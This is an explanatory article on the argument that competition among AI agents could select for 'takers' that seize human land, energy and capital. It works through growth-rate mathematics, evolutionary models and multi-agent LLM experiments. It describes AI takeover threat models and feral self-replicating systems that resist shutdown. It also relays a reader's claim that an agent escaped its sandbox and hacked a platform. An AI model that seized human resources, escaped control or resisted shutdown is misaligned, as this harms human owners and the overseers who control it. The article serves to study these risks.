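# Competitive pressure on AI agents to take resources that humans hold

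## The argument in outline

Competitive pressure on AI agents is one proposed way that people could lose land, energy and capital to AI without any human or machine intending to dispossess them. The argument takes its form from evolutionary biology. If AI agents compete, and those that take human property grow faster than those that don't, the takers will hold a growing share of the world's resources, whatever most agents wanted at the start. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, describes the underlying conflict of interest. It notes that a human economy and an AI economy on one finite planet may clash over energy, land or minerals, and that sufficiently capable AI may then disregard human property rights and capture all physical capital. The paper itself studies taxes and transfers in scenarios where this does not happen.

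In a hypothetical example, two AI-run industrial groups, Alder and Birch, each start with 100 units of productive capacity (power plants, and the factories and data centres that run on them). Each reinvests its output, so its capacity grows by a fifth every year. Humans next door hold another 50 units, which do not grow. Alder leaves the humans' land and power plants alone, while Birch takes 5 of the humans' units at the end of every year and adds them to its own capacity. After ten years, Alder has about 619 units, Birch has about 749 and the humans have none.

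The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how takers can strip humans of everything without coming to dominate the other AI agents. Birch's lead over Alder is only about 21 per cent, and it stops widening once the humans have nothing left, because both groups then grow at the same rate.

A *multipolar world* is one in which several powerful agents compete and none controls the rest. *Human-held resources* are the land, energy, materials, factories, computers and financial claims that humans own or occupy. *Expropriation* means taking a resource without its holder's free consent, by force, by fraud or by a change of rules. Alder is a *restrained agent*, one that acquires human-held resources only by buying them with the holder's consent. Birch is a *taker*, an agent that takes human-held resources whenever this helps it grow. *Selection pressure* is a consistent difference in how fast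 types of agent grow or are copied, which changes each type's share over time.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes how humans could lose ground even if the law holds and nobody takes their property. If even 1 per cent of new value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the existing owners' share of the economy falls geometrically, much as landed aristocracies declined during the Industrial Revolution. These owners may still live better than anyone does today. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also assumed strong protection of property when it looked at multipolar worlds, and on that assumption, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17*, humans who own capital become very wealthy. The argument that competition pushes AI agents to take resources applies where that protection fails.

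### Origins

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the logic for the settlement of other star systems. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) assumed that colonists vary in their values, that colonies act independently and that the expansion goes on for a long time. Under these assumptions, the colonists at the leading edge end up being those who move at the highest speed they can sustain, whatever the founders preferred. In his essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson writes that those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". But these colonists compete for empty places and do not take anything from others. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson even assumed that a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need.

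The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from unclaimed resources to owned ones. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he doubted that agents who spend some of their wealth on consciousness, play or friendship could in the long run keep single-minded competitors from expropriating them, whether by open assault or through legislation that favours the stronger side. Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), applied the reasoning to the AI agents that companies and armies deploy, and argued that agents with weaker constraints will generally outperform those with stronger ones because they have more options. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a talk published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), listed the need to protect frail biological humans among the disadvantages that good values might have in competition with values that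 prize growth and power for their own sake. Formal models have followed, including *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which estimates how quickly selection moves an AI population towards the type that grows fastest.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Many powerful AI agents compete, and none controls the rest.
2. The agents differ in restraint. Some leave human-held resources alone unless the owner sells; others take them when taking helps.
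3. The difference lasts. An agent that grows, copies itself or builds a successor passes on roughly the restraint it had.
4. Restraint slows growth, and goes on slowing it.
5. Nobody stops the takers. Neither humans nor other AI agents make taking cost more than it yields.

If all five hold for long enough, the takers gain resources that humans held, and their share of what AI agents control approaches 100%, even if it starts small.

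| Premise | What would make it fail | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Many agents compete | One agent, or one stable alliance, governs the rest | Rules and coalitions among the strongest agents |
| They differ in restraint | Every agent is restrained, and no taker ever arises | Whether selection acts on AI agents |
| The difference lasts | Designers or owners keep resetting how agents behave | Whether selection acts on AI agents |
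| Restraint slows growth | Human-held resources are a trivial part of the total, or buying is cheaper than seizing | How differences in growth rate change who holds what; Population growth and the income of human owners; What leaving human-held resources alone costs, early and late; Seizing compared with buying; AI agents that compete on behalf of humans |
| Nobody stops the takers | Owners can defend themselves, or strong agents defend them | Respect for ownership as a stable strategy; Owners too weak to defend themselves; Colonial competition for indigenous land; Rules and coalitions among the strongest agents |

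The premises about variation, persistence and unequal growth are a special case of the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks applies those conditions to AI in general. Whether AI systems meet them is disputed, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cites continuing debate over when and how far evolutionary processes occur in such systems.

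Humans can lose their resources even if not all the premises hold. One agent strong enough to take them is sufficient if nobody protects the humans. In the example, Birch never comes close to dominating Alder, yet the humans end with nothing because Birch can take what they have and Alder does not intervene. Selection adds a reason to expect that takers will become more common and that agents which might have protected humans will weaken relative to them. The last premise therefore matters most to human owners. If somebody reliably stops takers, restraint puts an agent at little disadvantage, since an agent no longer gains by taking.

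Bostrom pointed out that losing a competition can also mean more than one thing. Restrained agents might run out of resources and disappear, which is the usual result in biology. They might persist indefinitely, without declining in number, while their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. Or they might see from the growth figures that they are falling behind and drop their restraint, which adds to the number of takers just as a new taker would. Bostrom expected that powers which foresee being outcompeted would cut back in advance on commitments that put them at a disadvantage, so selection could change agents' policies while they are still strong.

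### Competition and intention

A better-known argument about AI and human property does not involve competition. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers a single AI that is indifferent to humans. It takes what they have because more matter and energy serve almost any goal. The sun holds far more energy than the biosphere, but this does not protect humans, since the AI can harvest both, and Earth would freeze anyway if the AI enclosed the sun. On this account, the outcome depends entirely on the AI's goals. Horses survived in smaller numbers after losing their economic use because some people like them, and an AI that liked having humans around would spare humans too, though Soares thinks we do not know how to build one.

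Under competition, the same liking becomes a handicap, because an agent that spares human land out of affection grows more slowly than a rival without that affection. Successfully giving one AI decent values would therefore settle much less than it does in Soares's scenario. In a comment under the essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that keeping humans alive would take so few of an AI society's resources that even a slight preference for doing so could be enough to save them. War between AI systems changes this, because systems in conflict may need to develop fast, or to take resources from humans, to win. A couple of days' lead barely changes what society as a whole obtains in the long run, but it can bring one actor "a much larger share of total resources". Christiano called this the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

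Suppose two AI systems are racing to develop a thousand sites, and clearing a human city would save one of them three days. The sites would be developed either way, at most three days sooner, so the world as a whole would gain almost nothing from clearing the city. But if each site goes to whichever system arrives first, three days could decide which one ends up with most of them. A single delay can therefore be ruinous for the agent that suffers it, provided a short lead turns into a lasting win.

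Soares answered that he did not particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and traced the disagreement to how hard it would be for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If that is easy, a multipolar world lasts only briefly, and competition has little time to weaken the agents' restraint. The fate of human property then depends on the winner's values, which is the problem Soares started from.

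Where competition does last, what most people prefer may matter little. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Farmers drew more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers did, so they supported larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Assadi offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence, but it closely fits the argument about takers, because foraging could all but vanish without any forager band preferring agriculture or any farmer trying to end foraging.

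There are smaller cases in ordinary commerce. AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* imagines a firm that would like to use a less dangerous pesticide at higher cost, but customers move to a seller who uses the cheaper one, and nobody is better off. The same page includes the objections that no known case of this kind has had an outcome on the scale of an existential risk, and that AI might ease such traps as well as worsen them. Assadi similarly concedes that many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, seemingly to their own economic cost, and that constitutions and religions have kept features for centuries that do not look like competitive advantages. He replies that modern societies live far above subsistence, and that technology changes too quickly for selection to remove inefficiencies at any one stage. Neither condition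 has to last. This seems right, though it also means that the recent past is weak evidence for or against the argument.

Humans can lose resources even if most AIs care about human welfare. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that all value human welfare to some degree, and treats care for humans as a public good among them. Whatever one AI gives to humans benefits every other AI that cares, so each has a reason to let the others give. In the same model, a single AI with some resources and too little concern for humans is enough to bring the human share down to a given level in finite time, even if all the others show restraint. If nine agents in ten refrain from taking human resources but do nothing to protect them, human owners are still exposed to the tenth.

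Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw the opposite conclusion in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future. They suppose that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values. If a single AI wins out, there is a one-in-ten chance that it shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humanity could gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states often have. They tentatively judge the outcome with many AIs safer, but grant that humanity could end up a "civilian casualty" of conflict between them.

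Competition between AIs can also give humans somewhere to flee. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers an AI far stronger than any government, which can take what it wants. If equally strong rivals are nearby, the people it robs can flee to one of them permanently, and that prospect may persuade it to take only a little. The threat works only while humans have something to offer, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that the value of their cooperation falls to zero as the AIs cease to depend on them, however many AIs there are. People who flee must also leave their land and power plants behind. The thought experiment holds the size of the friendly tenth fixed, but if sparing humans slows growth, that share will shrink, and how fast depends on how large the difference in growth is and how long it lasts.

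## How differences in growth rate change who holds what

In the example of the two industrial groups, Birch's lead over Alder stopped widening at about 21 per cent, but a lasting difference in growth rates would have kept widening it. If Alder had grown by 18 per cent a year and Birch by 20, with no seizure, Alder would have had 85 per cent of Birch's capacity after ten years and 19 per cent after a hundred.

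### The share equation

Let R stand for the resources that restrained agents control and T for those that takers control. Suppose that each group reinvests what it earns and grows at a constant rate:

dR/dt = g_R · R

dT/dt = g_T · T

Call the gap between the two rates Δg = g_T − g_R. The logarithm of R/T then falls by Δg every year, so

R/T = (R₀/T₀) · exp(−Δg · t)

where R₀ and T₀ are the starting amounts and t is the time in years. Only the gap affects the ratio. If both groups grew five points a year faster, R/T would follow the same path.

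The restrained agents' share of everything that AI agents control is s = R/(R + T). Differentiating s and substituting the two growth equations gives

ds/dt = −Δg · s(1 − s)

This is the simplest case of the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced to model games in which successful strategies multiply. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) gives the general form for any number of types, in which each type's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in the population. The biologist Mallet even calls natural selection and competition for resources identical, since both depend entirely on differences in growth per head.

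The factor s(1 − s) is small when one type holds nearly everything, so a takeover by takers would be hard to see early on. Suppose restrained agents start with 99 per cent of resources and takers outgrow them by ten percentage points a year. The restrained agents still hold 91 per cent after 23 years, but they fall to half after 46 years and to 1 per cent after 92. With a gap of one point a year, these changes would take ten times as long.

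The model assumes that agents never switch type and that takers seize nothing from restrained agents. As Hofbauer and Sigmund point out, it also requires either an infinitely large population or averages over many possible histories. A world with a few giant AI agents offers neither, so luck could outweigh a small difference in growth rates.

The most doubtful assumption is that growth rates stay constant. In biology, the best behaviour for one individual often depends on what the others do, which Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, call frequency dependence. Suppose that takers outgrow restrained agents by ten points when takers are rare, because most property is unguarded, and fall behind by ten points when nearly everyone is a taker, because takers then waste their resources fighting each other. If the gap changes evenly between those extremes, the population settles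 at half takers and half restrained agents. If the numbers are reversed, because restrained agents punish takers effectively as long as takers are few, then takers die out if they start below half and win if they start above it. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that, when individuals meet at random in pairs, two types have only three possible outcomes apart from a permanent tie: one type wins whatever the starting shares, the two coexist, or the winner depends on the starting shares. The argument about takers usually assumes the first outcome.

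### A lasting penalty and a one-off delay

A *growth penalty* is a lasting reduction in growth rate caused by restraint. A *one-off delay* is time lost once, after which growth continues at the full rate. The *doubling time* is the time an agent needs to double the resources it controls.

If two agents start at equal size and restraint makes one grow slower by a fraction p, that agent doubles only (1 − p)n times while its rival doubles n times, so its size relative to the rival falls to 2^(−pn). If restraint instead delays the agent once by a time d, and both agents have a doubling time D, the agent stays d/D doublings behind and its relative size is 2^(−d/D). The damage from slower growth therefore increases with the number of doublings ahead, however long each one takes, while the damage from a single delay depends on how fast the agents double and doesn't change as they keep growing.

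Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts of power, and the Sun gives off 3.8×10²⁶ watts. Suppose that the unrestrained rival grows from the first figure to the second, which takes about 44 doublings.

| What restraint costs | Restrained agent's size relative to its rival |
|---|---|
| Growth 10% slower throughout | About 5% |
| Growth 1% slower throughout | About 74% |
| Growth slower by one part in a billion throughout | No visible difference |
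| One month lost, doubling time of a year | 94% |
| One month lost, doubling time of a month | 50% |
| One month lost, doubling time of a week | About 5% |

A growth penalty of one part in a billion would take a billion doublings to cut an agent to half its rival's size, and the universe doesn't have enough resources for that many. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) puts the number of stars in the reachable universe at around 10²². Going from the output of one star to that of all of them would add only about 73 doublings to the 44 needed to reach the output of one. Over all 117 doublings, a 1 per cent penalty would leave the restrained agent at 44 per cent of its rival's size, and a 10 per cent penalty would leave it at 0.03 per cent.

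A temporary penalty on growth leaves an agent a fixed number of doublings behind its rival. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so sunlight that falls here can power only about 13 of the 44 doublings. If restraint slowed an agent by 10 per cent during those 13 doublings and did not slow it afterwards, the agent would end up 1.3 doublings behind and remain at about 40 per cent of its rival's size. How long a penalty lasts can therefore matter as much as its size, and any estimate of how far sparing humans would set an agent back has to include both.

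Some forecasters take the table's range of doubling times seriously. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay on AI and economic growth, countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. At that pace, an agent that delays for a month loses 0.2 per cent. The essay estimates that physical capital would double in about a year soon after AI can do all human work, and it considers doublings within weeks plausible at the limits of technology. A month spent negotiating with human landowners would matter little at today's growth rate, but it would be ruinous for an agent if capital doubled within weeks.

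### When growth is not exponential

An agent that loses a month while doublings take a year falls to 94 per cent of its rival's size. If growth later speeds up until doublings take a week, the delayed agent's relative size depends on why growth sped up. If each agent speeds up only through its own progress, the delayed agent remains a month behind. A month is now more than four doublings, so the agent falls to 5 per cent of its rival's size. If new technology instead reaches both agents on the same date, they speed up together and the delayed agent stays at 94 per cent.

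Forethought applies similar reasoning to countries. If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes never change. If growth instead becomes faster as an economy gets larger, the larger country's relative lead increases, even though both follow the same rule. Suppose an agent's growth rate is proportional to its size, and one agent starts with 100 units and another with 95. When the first reaches 1,000 units, the second has 655, and when the first reaches 100,000, the second has fewer than 1,900. A small early sacrifice that would be harmless under exponential growth would therefore be enough to make a restrained agent insignificant.

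One fairly convincing objection to this, according to Forethought, is that those who fall behind can copy technology the leader had to discover. Countries that trade also grow more like one large economy, so a leader with less than half of world output could not pull away from a bloc of all the others. The essay also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to greatly speed up growth.

Growth slower than exponential protects the smaller agent. *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013) uses a growth law that the biologists Szathmáry and Maynard Smith proposed for self-copying molecules before life began:

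dx/dt = k · x^q

Here x is the amount of a molecule and k sets its copying speed. With q = 1, growth is exponential. With q = ½, growth is *parabolic*, and the amount eventually grows as the square of time. A type whose k is 10 per cent lower then settles at 81 per cent of its rival's amount, and the effect of a one-off delay disappears over time. This happens because each type's growth per unit declines as that type becomes more abundant, which slows the more abundant type more.

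In the chemistry, this happens because a new strand tends to stick to the strand it was copied from, which slows further copying. *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold* (2024) simulated populations of such molecules and found that nearly all types could coexist if populations were large and differences in copying speed were small. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (2026) explains that when replicators grow exponentially on a shared resource, the best one's population levels off while all the others shrink and disappear. AI agents would avoid that outcome only if each agent's growth slowed as it got larger, perhaps because large organisations are hard to coordinate. An energy shortage that slowed all agents equally would not help the smaller ones catch up.

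### When unclaimed resources run out

Ecologists often model crowding with the logistic equation, in which growth per head falls towards zero as the total approaches a fixed limit. If two agents share one limit and the restrained one always grows 10 per cent slower than its rival, the formula 2^(−pn) still holds, but n is now the number of doublings the rival completes before growth stops. After that, the ratio stays constant. On the figures above, the rival would end with about 95 per cent of the Sun's output and the restrained agent with about 5 per cent. With a 1 per cent penalty, the split would be roughly 58 to 42.

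The ratio stays fixed only if holdings are secure. Sandberg assumes they are, because an owner facing invasion could destroy the resources and leave the invader with a loss. On that assumption, a leader that claims the solar system while it is ahead can make an otherwise temporary lead permanent, as Forethought also argues.

Agents do not necessarily claim resources in proportion to their size. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place at the same time to claim distant stars. The richer group can send a probe to every destination the poorer one chooses and use its extra resources to make those probes faster. If each group can see what the other is doing, and neither has reached a physical speed limit, the richer group arrives first everywhere. An agent 94 per cent the size of its rival could then get none of the contested sites. Forethought leaves open whether a country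 with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 90 per cent of the solar system in this way.

A group can also arrive sooner by delaying its launch. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources launches at once and reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. The other group would need 361 years if it launched immediately, but can arrive in 214 if it first gathers resources from nearby stars. It needs at least 7 years of gathering to win, but taking more than 40 gives the first group too long a start. Over very long distances, speed matters far more than starting date. For a journey of a billion light years at close to the speed of light, it is worth waiting a year to go faster by one part in a billion.

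A fixed total is much harsher on slower-growing agents if they must keep competing for it. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent interest and the other 2.01. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, drawing on each account in proportion to its balance. Eventually the depositor earning 2.01 per cent has all the money. If the two start with equal savings, this takes nearly 190,000 years. The other account reaches zero only because Hardin assumes that a penny cannot be divided; otherwise it would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero.

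As long as g_R is above zero, restrained agents control more every year, however fast their share falls, so a falling share does not by itself make them poorer, let alone extinct. In the 44-doublings example, the agent with the 10 per cent penalty ends up with some 900 billion times the power that humanity uses now. Restrained agents' holdings shrink only if the total stops growing while agents go on losing and replacing what they have, as in Hardin's bank, or if somebody takes those holdings. The risk of seizure grows as their share falls, because winning a fight depends on relative strength.

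### Three routes to the same loss

Takers may come to outnumber restrained agents because they grow faster. This is selection in the strict sense, because the population changes even if no agent changes its behaviour. It requires a lasting difference in growth rate (Δg) between the two types, and Assadi noted that rapid technological change may keep the difference from lasting. Carlsmith distinguishes wasteful races, which leave everyone worse off, from competition with "locust-like" agents, which value consuming resources quickly for its own sake and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. If a race slows all agents equally, Δg is zero and shares do not change. Agents that dislike the waste could agree to stop it, but a locust-like agent has no reason to join them.

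A single capable taker can also dispossess humans while takers remain rare. Suppose that a thousand AI agents, one of them a taker, start with one unit each and double their holdings every year, while humans hold 50 units that do not grow. After six years the taker has 64 units, and if that is enough to overpower the humans, it can take all 50 of theirs. This would leave the humans with nothing, but takers' share of AI-held resources would rise only from 0.1 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent.

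Rapid growth could turn a small agent into a capable one. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers an AI company that has acquired a trillion dollars' worth of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about 400 trillion. Nine doublings would put the company ahead, which would take nine months if its capital doubled monthly. The essay calls this plausible but unlikely. A comment on the LessWrong version argues that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a long enough head start in AI and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Size may not matter for some threats. A reader of Carlsmith's talk suggested that an agent with few resources might be able to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would destroy everything it reached.

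Restrained agents may also foresee being overtaken and start taking first, as Bostrom expected of powers that see themselves losing. They would be acting on a forecast, which may be wrong, before any type has outgrown another. An agent whose restraint slows its growth by 10 per cent falls to half its rival's size after ten of the rival's doublings. If it drops its restraint then, it keeps pace from that point on but stays at half. An agent that expects to give up restraint eventually therefore has a reason to do so early. With a 1 per cent penalty, the same wait leaves it only 7 per cent smaller than its rival, so other reasons for restraint are more likely to prevail.

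Foresight can also encourage restraint. In an essay, Forethought imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom join forces to outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the winners from doing the same to the other 25, so people who foresee this might prefer that no group start. Forethought doubts that this concern would hold back a country whose government can prevent its own economy from splitting.

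## Whether selection acts on AI agents

The share equation describes any two groups that grow at different rates. It applies to restrained agents and takers only if restraint is a trait that agents pass on. In 1970 Lewontin wrote that a population can evolve by natural selection only if its members vary, their descendants resemble them, and some variants leave more descendants than others. These conditions do not require genes, and Darwin extended natural selection to languages.

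Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for selection. Agents vary because armies, companies and private users set them different goals. A new system resembles older ones if its developer adapts an existing model, reuses its training data or imitates its behavior. Agents that are more accurate or efficient, or that merely seem more useful, spread further. Hendrycks also expects AI generations to become very short, perhaps minutes long, which would give selection time to work within one human lifetime.

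Hendrycks argues that selection favours selfish agents because weaker constraints give an agent an advantage. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent earns more whenever an undetected offence is profitable, and other companies copy it. Selfishness here means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often in ways that harm others, and it doesn't require malice. Male lions, for example, often kill other males' cubs, and genes for doing so spread because the mothers then mate again sooner.

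Under Hendrycks's definition, even an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often behaving selfishly. An agent could be selfish in this sense without taking anything a human owns, so evidence that selection favours selfishness would not by itself show that it favours taking resources from humans.

### Breeding and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they think this settles very little. Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike because the conditions hold in both cases. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. Dogs also satisfy the conditions, but breeders kill dogs that attack people, or keep them from mating, and over many generations this makes dogs meek.

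The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In his "Darwinian space", each evolving population has a position along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and whether small changes in design bring small changes in success. Most computer viruses are a marginal case of evolution because they multiply without varying. Empires are also a marginal case because they grow at different rates but have no clear offspring.

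AI systems differ somewhat from the typical Darwinian case, according to Boudry and Friederich. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. Developers borrow ideas from rivals, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers can replace a whole design at once. Most importantly, people with some foresight choose both which changes to make and which systems survive.

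Borrowing between AI lineages may be weaker evidence against selection than some suggest. It makes family trees hard to draw, but it can also speed up adaptation. Bacteria, for example, acquire genes from unrelated lineages, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics quickly. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes a similar possibility, in which a language model works out what it needs to replicate, then finds and adds the code.

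Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral once it escapes that control. They concede that a domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some people breed dogs for viciousness, and an army could select its AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copies. A company could likewise breed agents that are docile towards the company but take property from everyone else.

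Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about feral systems, meaning AI systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money over many generations. They would expect such systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they add that a very intelligent system might plan its own descendants instead of leaving them to blind selection.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make nearly the same distinction. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*, they warn that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert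 resources vital to human survival. Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that humans keep complete and centralised control over AI reproduction.

The remaining dispute is largely about how close the danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry classifies the evolutionary methods that developers now use to improve prompts and models as domestication, because humans set the benchmarks and decide what to copy. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. Boudry rejects that principle as a general rule in *What Does AI Want?* but endorses their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Neither side has a measure of when selection by humans has given way to selection by an ecosystem.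 In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to supply one.

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay offers a counterexample. The reader says an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its sandbox, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and kept moving its control channel between public services over a weekend. Such an escape shows that an agent can evade human control for a while, but selection would begin only if escaped agents left varied copies that went on competing with one another.

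### Machines that build machines

Breeders can select only for traits they can detect. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), analyzes what happens under a similar limit, when profit-seeking firms choose among machines whose software they cannot fully see.

In the model, each firm runs one unit of hardware and uses e units of electricity to produce f(e) units of output, either consumer goods or new hardware. The total supply of electricity is fixed. Software determines how the output is divided. A machine with parameter h builds h units of new hardware first and then turns the rest into consumer goods. It installs a copy of its own software on all the hardware it builds. People own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine, but they cannot edit its software.

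If every machine has h = 1, each one replaces itself exactly once and people receive the rest, which is the efficient outcome. Suppose a copying error produces a machine with h = 1.1. If it gets enough electricity, its lineage grows by 10% each generation and is 117 times as large after fifty generations, while an ordinary machine's lineage stays the same size.

Whether such a line can spread depends on what buyers know. If they can see the software, each type of machine can have its own price. Ely and Szentes construct an equilibrium in which machines with h above 1 have a price of zero. A firm that owned one would have to power it while it made more than one worthless copy before anything saleable, and the sales would not cover the electricity. Firms therefore leave these machines unplugged, and the line dies out. Transparency does not guarantee this outcome, because if every type sold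 at the same price, firms would power them all alike and the self-promoting ones would spread.

If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell at one price and receive the same amount of electricity. The efficient equilibrium still exists, but any machine with h above 1 can invade it. In the only stable equilibrium, machines produce only more machines, and people consume nothing. Each machine has just enough electricity to build one successor, so no variant can multiply faster.

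The most striking result concerns buyers who know a good deal. Suppose that they see how many machines a firm has built, with an error of at most a in either direction, and destroy every batch whose reading is too high to have come from an efficient machine. A variant's growth factor per generation is then

h · G(1 + a − h)

where G(x) is the probability that the error is below x. At h = 1 this equals 1. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability density of errors is continuous, so it must fall to zero at the limit. As h rises slightly above 1, the machine therefore gains copies in proportion to the excess, while the risk of detection at first hardly increases. Some small departure from efficiency always pays, however accurate the monitoring. Any imperfection leaves the outcome with no consumption as the only stable one.

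The theorem describes where the economy ends up, and a numerical example suggests that getting there could take a long time. If monitoring errors can reach 10 per cent, and become steadily rarer towards that limit, buyers catch a machine that builds 1 per cent too many copies about once in 200 rounds, and its line doubles in about 140 generations. If errors can reach only 1 per cent, the fastest-growing variant needs nearly 14,000 generations to double. Making monitoring ten times as accurate thus slows the spread a hundredfold, which may give people enough time to notice and replace the software.

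The result also depends on the assumption about errors. If every error up to 10 per cent were equally likely, buyers would catch the machine with 1 per cent too many copies once in twenty rounds, and its line would shrink. The model also has no authority that could halt all the machines and restart from a clean copy as consumption fell.

People own every firm and all the electricity throughout the model, but by the end their property yields them nothing. The model therefore supports the claim that selection can ruin human owners even while they control the electricity. It offers no evidence about expropriation, because nothing in it involves theft. It also treats variants as copying errors, whereas AI systems may come to design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) accounts for this by replacing random mutation with directed design.

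### Experiments with populations of agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes an experiment designed to meet Lewontin's conditions. Each run began with twenty agents that used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, the agents answered an arithmetic question and earned 100 units of currency. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

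In one of the two markets, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text) they produced. At the start, an average agent lost a little over 200 units a round under either rule, so its opening balance of 1,000 units would last about five rounds.

Across ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent where errors were costly. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37 to 10 per cent, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Selection was severe in this market. In eight of its ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from a single founder. Their prompts had acquired instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". In a control group with random removals and no payments, accuracy went from 38 to 67 per cent, a change that was not statistically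 significant.

Accuracy collapsed because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, and selection against long answers removed the working. No one rewarded wrong answers, and the agents could not have been scheming, because they never learned the payment rule and had no memory of earlier rounds. Selection could remove restraint towards humans in a similar way if that restraint happened to accompany behaviour that is selected against, such as asking for permission. But the experiment has no property to seize, and the agents do not trade or meet.

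*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines selection among agents whose behaviour can harm others. It describes a simulation of 512 users, each of whom chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. The models had written their strategies in advance as computer programs. After each generation of games, every user looked at one other user and was somewhat more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The simulation ran for 2,000 generations and was repeated a hundred times for each game and group size.

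In three games, what benefits an individual player conflicts with what benefits the group. In the public goods game, the players' contributions double and everyone shares the total equally. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. The common pool game most resembles a contest over land or energy. Players harvest a stock that regrows, and each can take a modest amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the larger amount in the first round, the stock is permanently depleted.

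| Game | Collective-minded users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective-minded users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Welfare here runs from 0 per cent, the worst total the group could have earned, to 100 per cent, the best. Selfish instructions dominated all three games in large groups. Willis and colleagues think that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of cooperators by chance and earned enough to attract imitators. Group size also changes how much a contributor gets back in the public goods game, from half of what it gives in a group of four to about 3 per cent in a group of 64.

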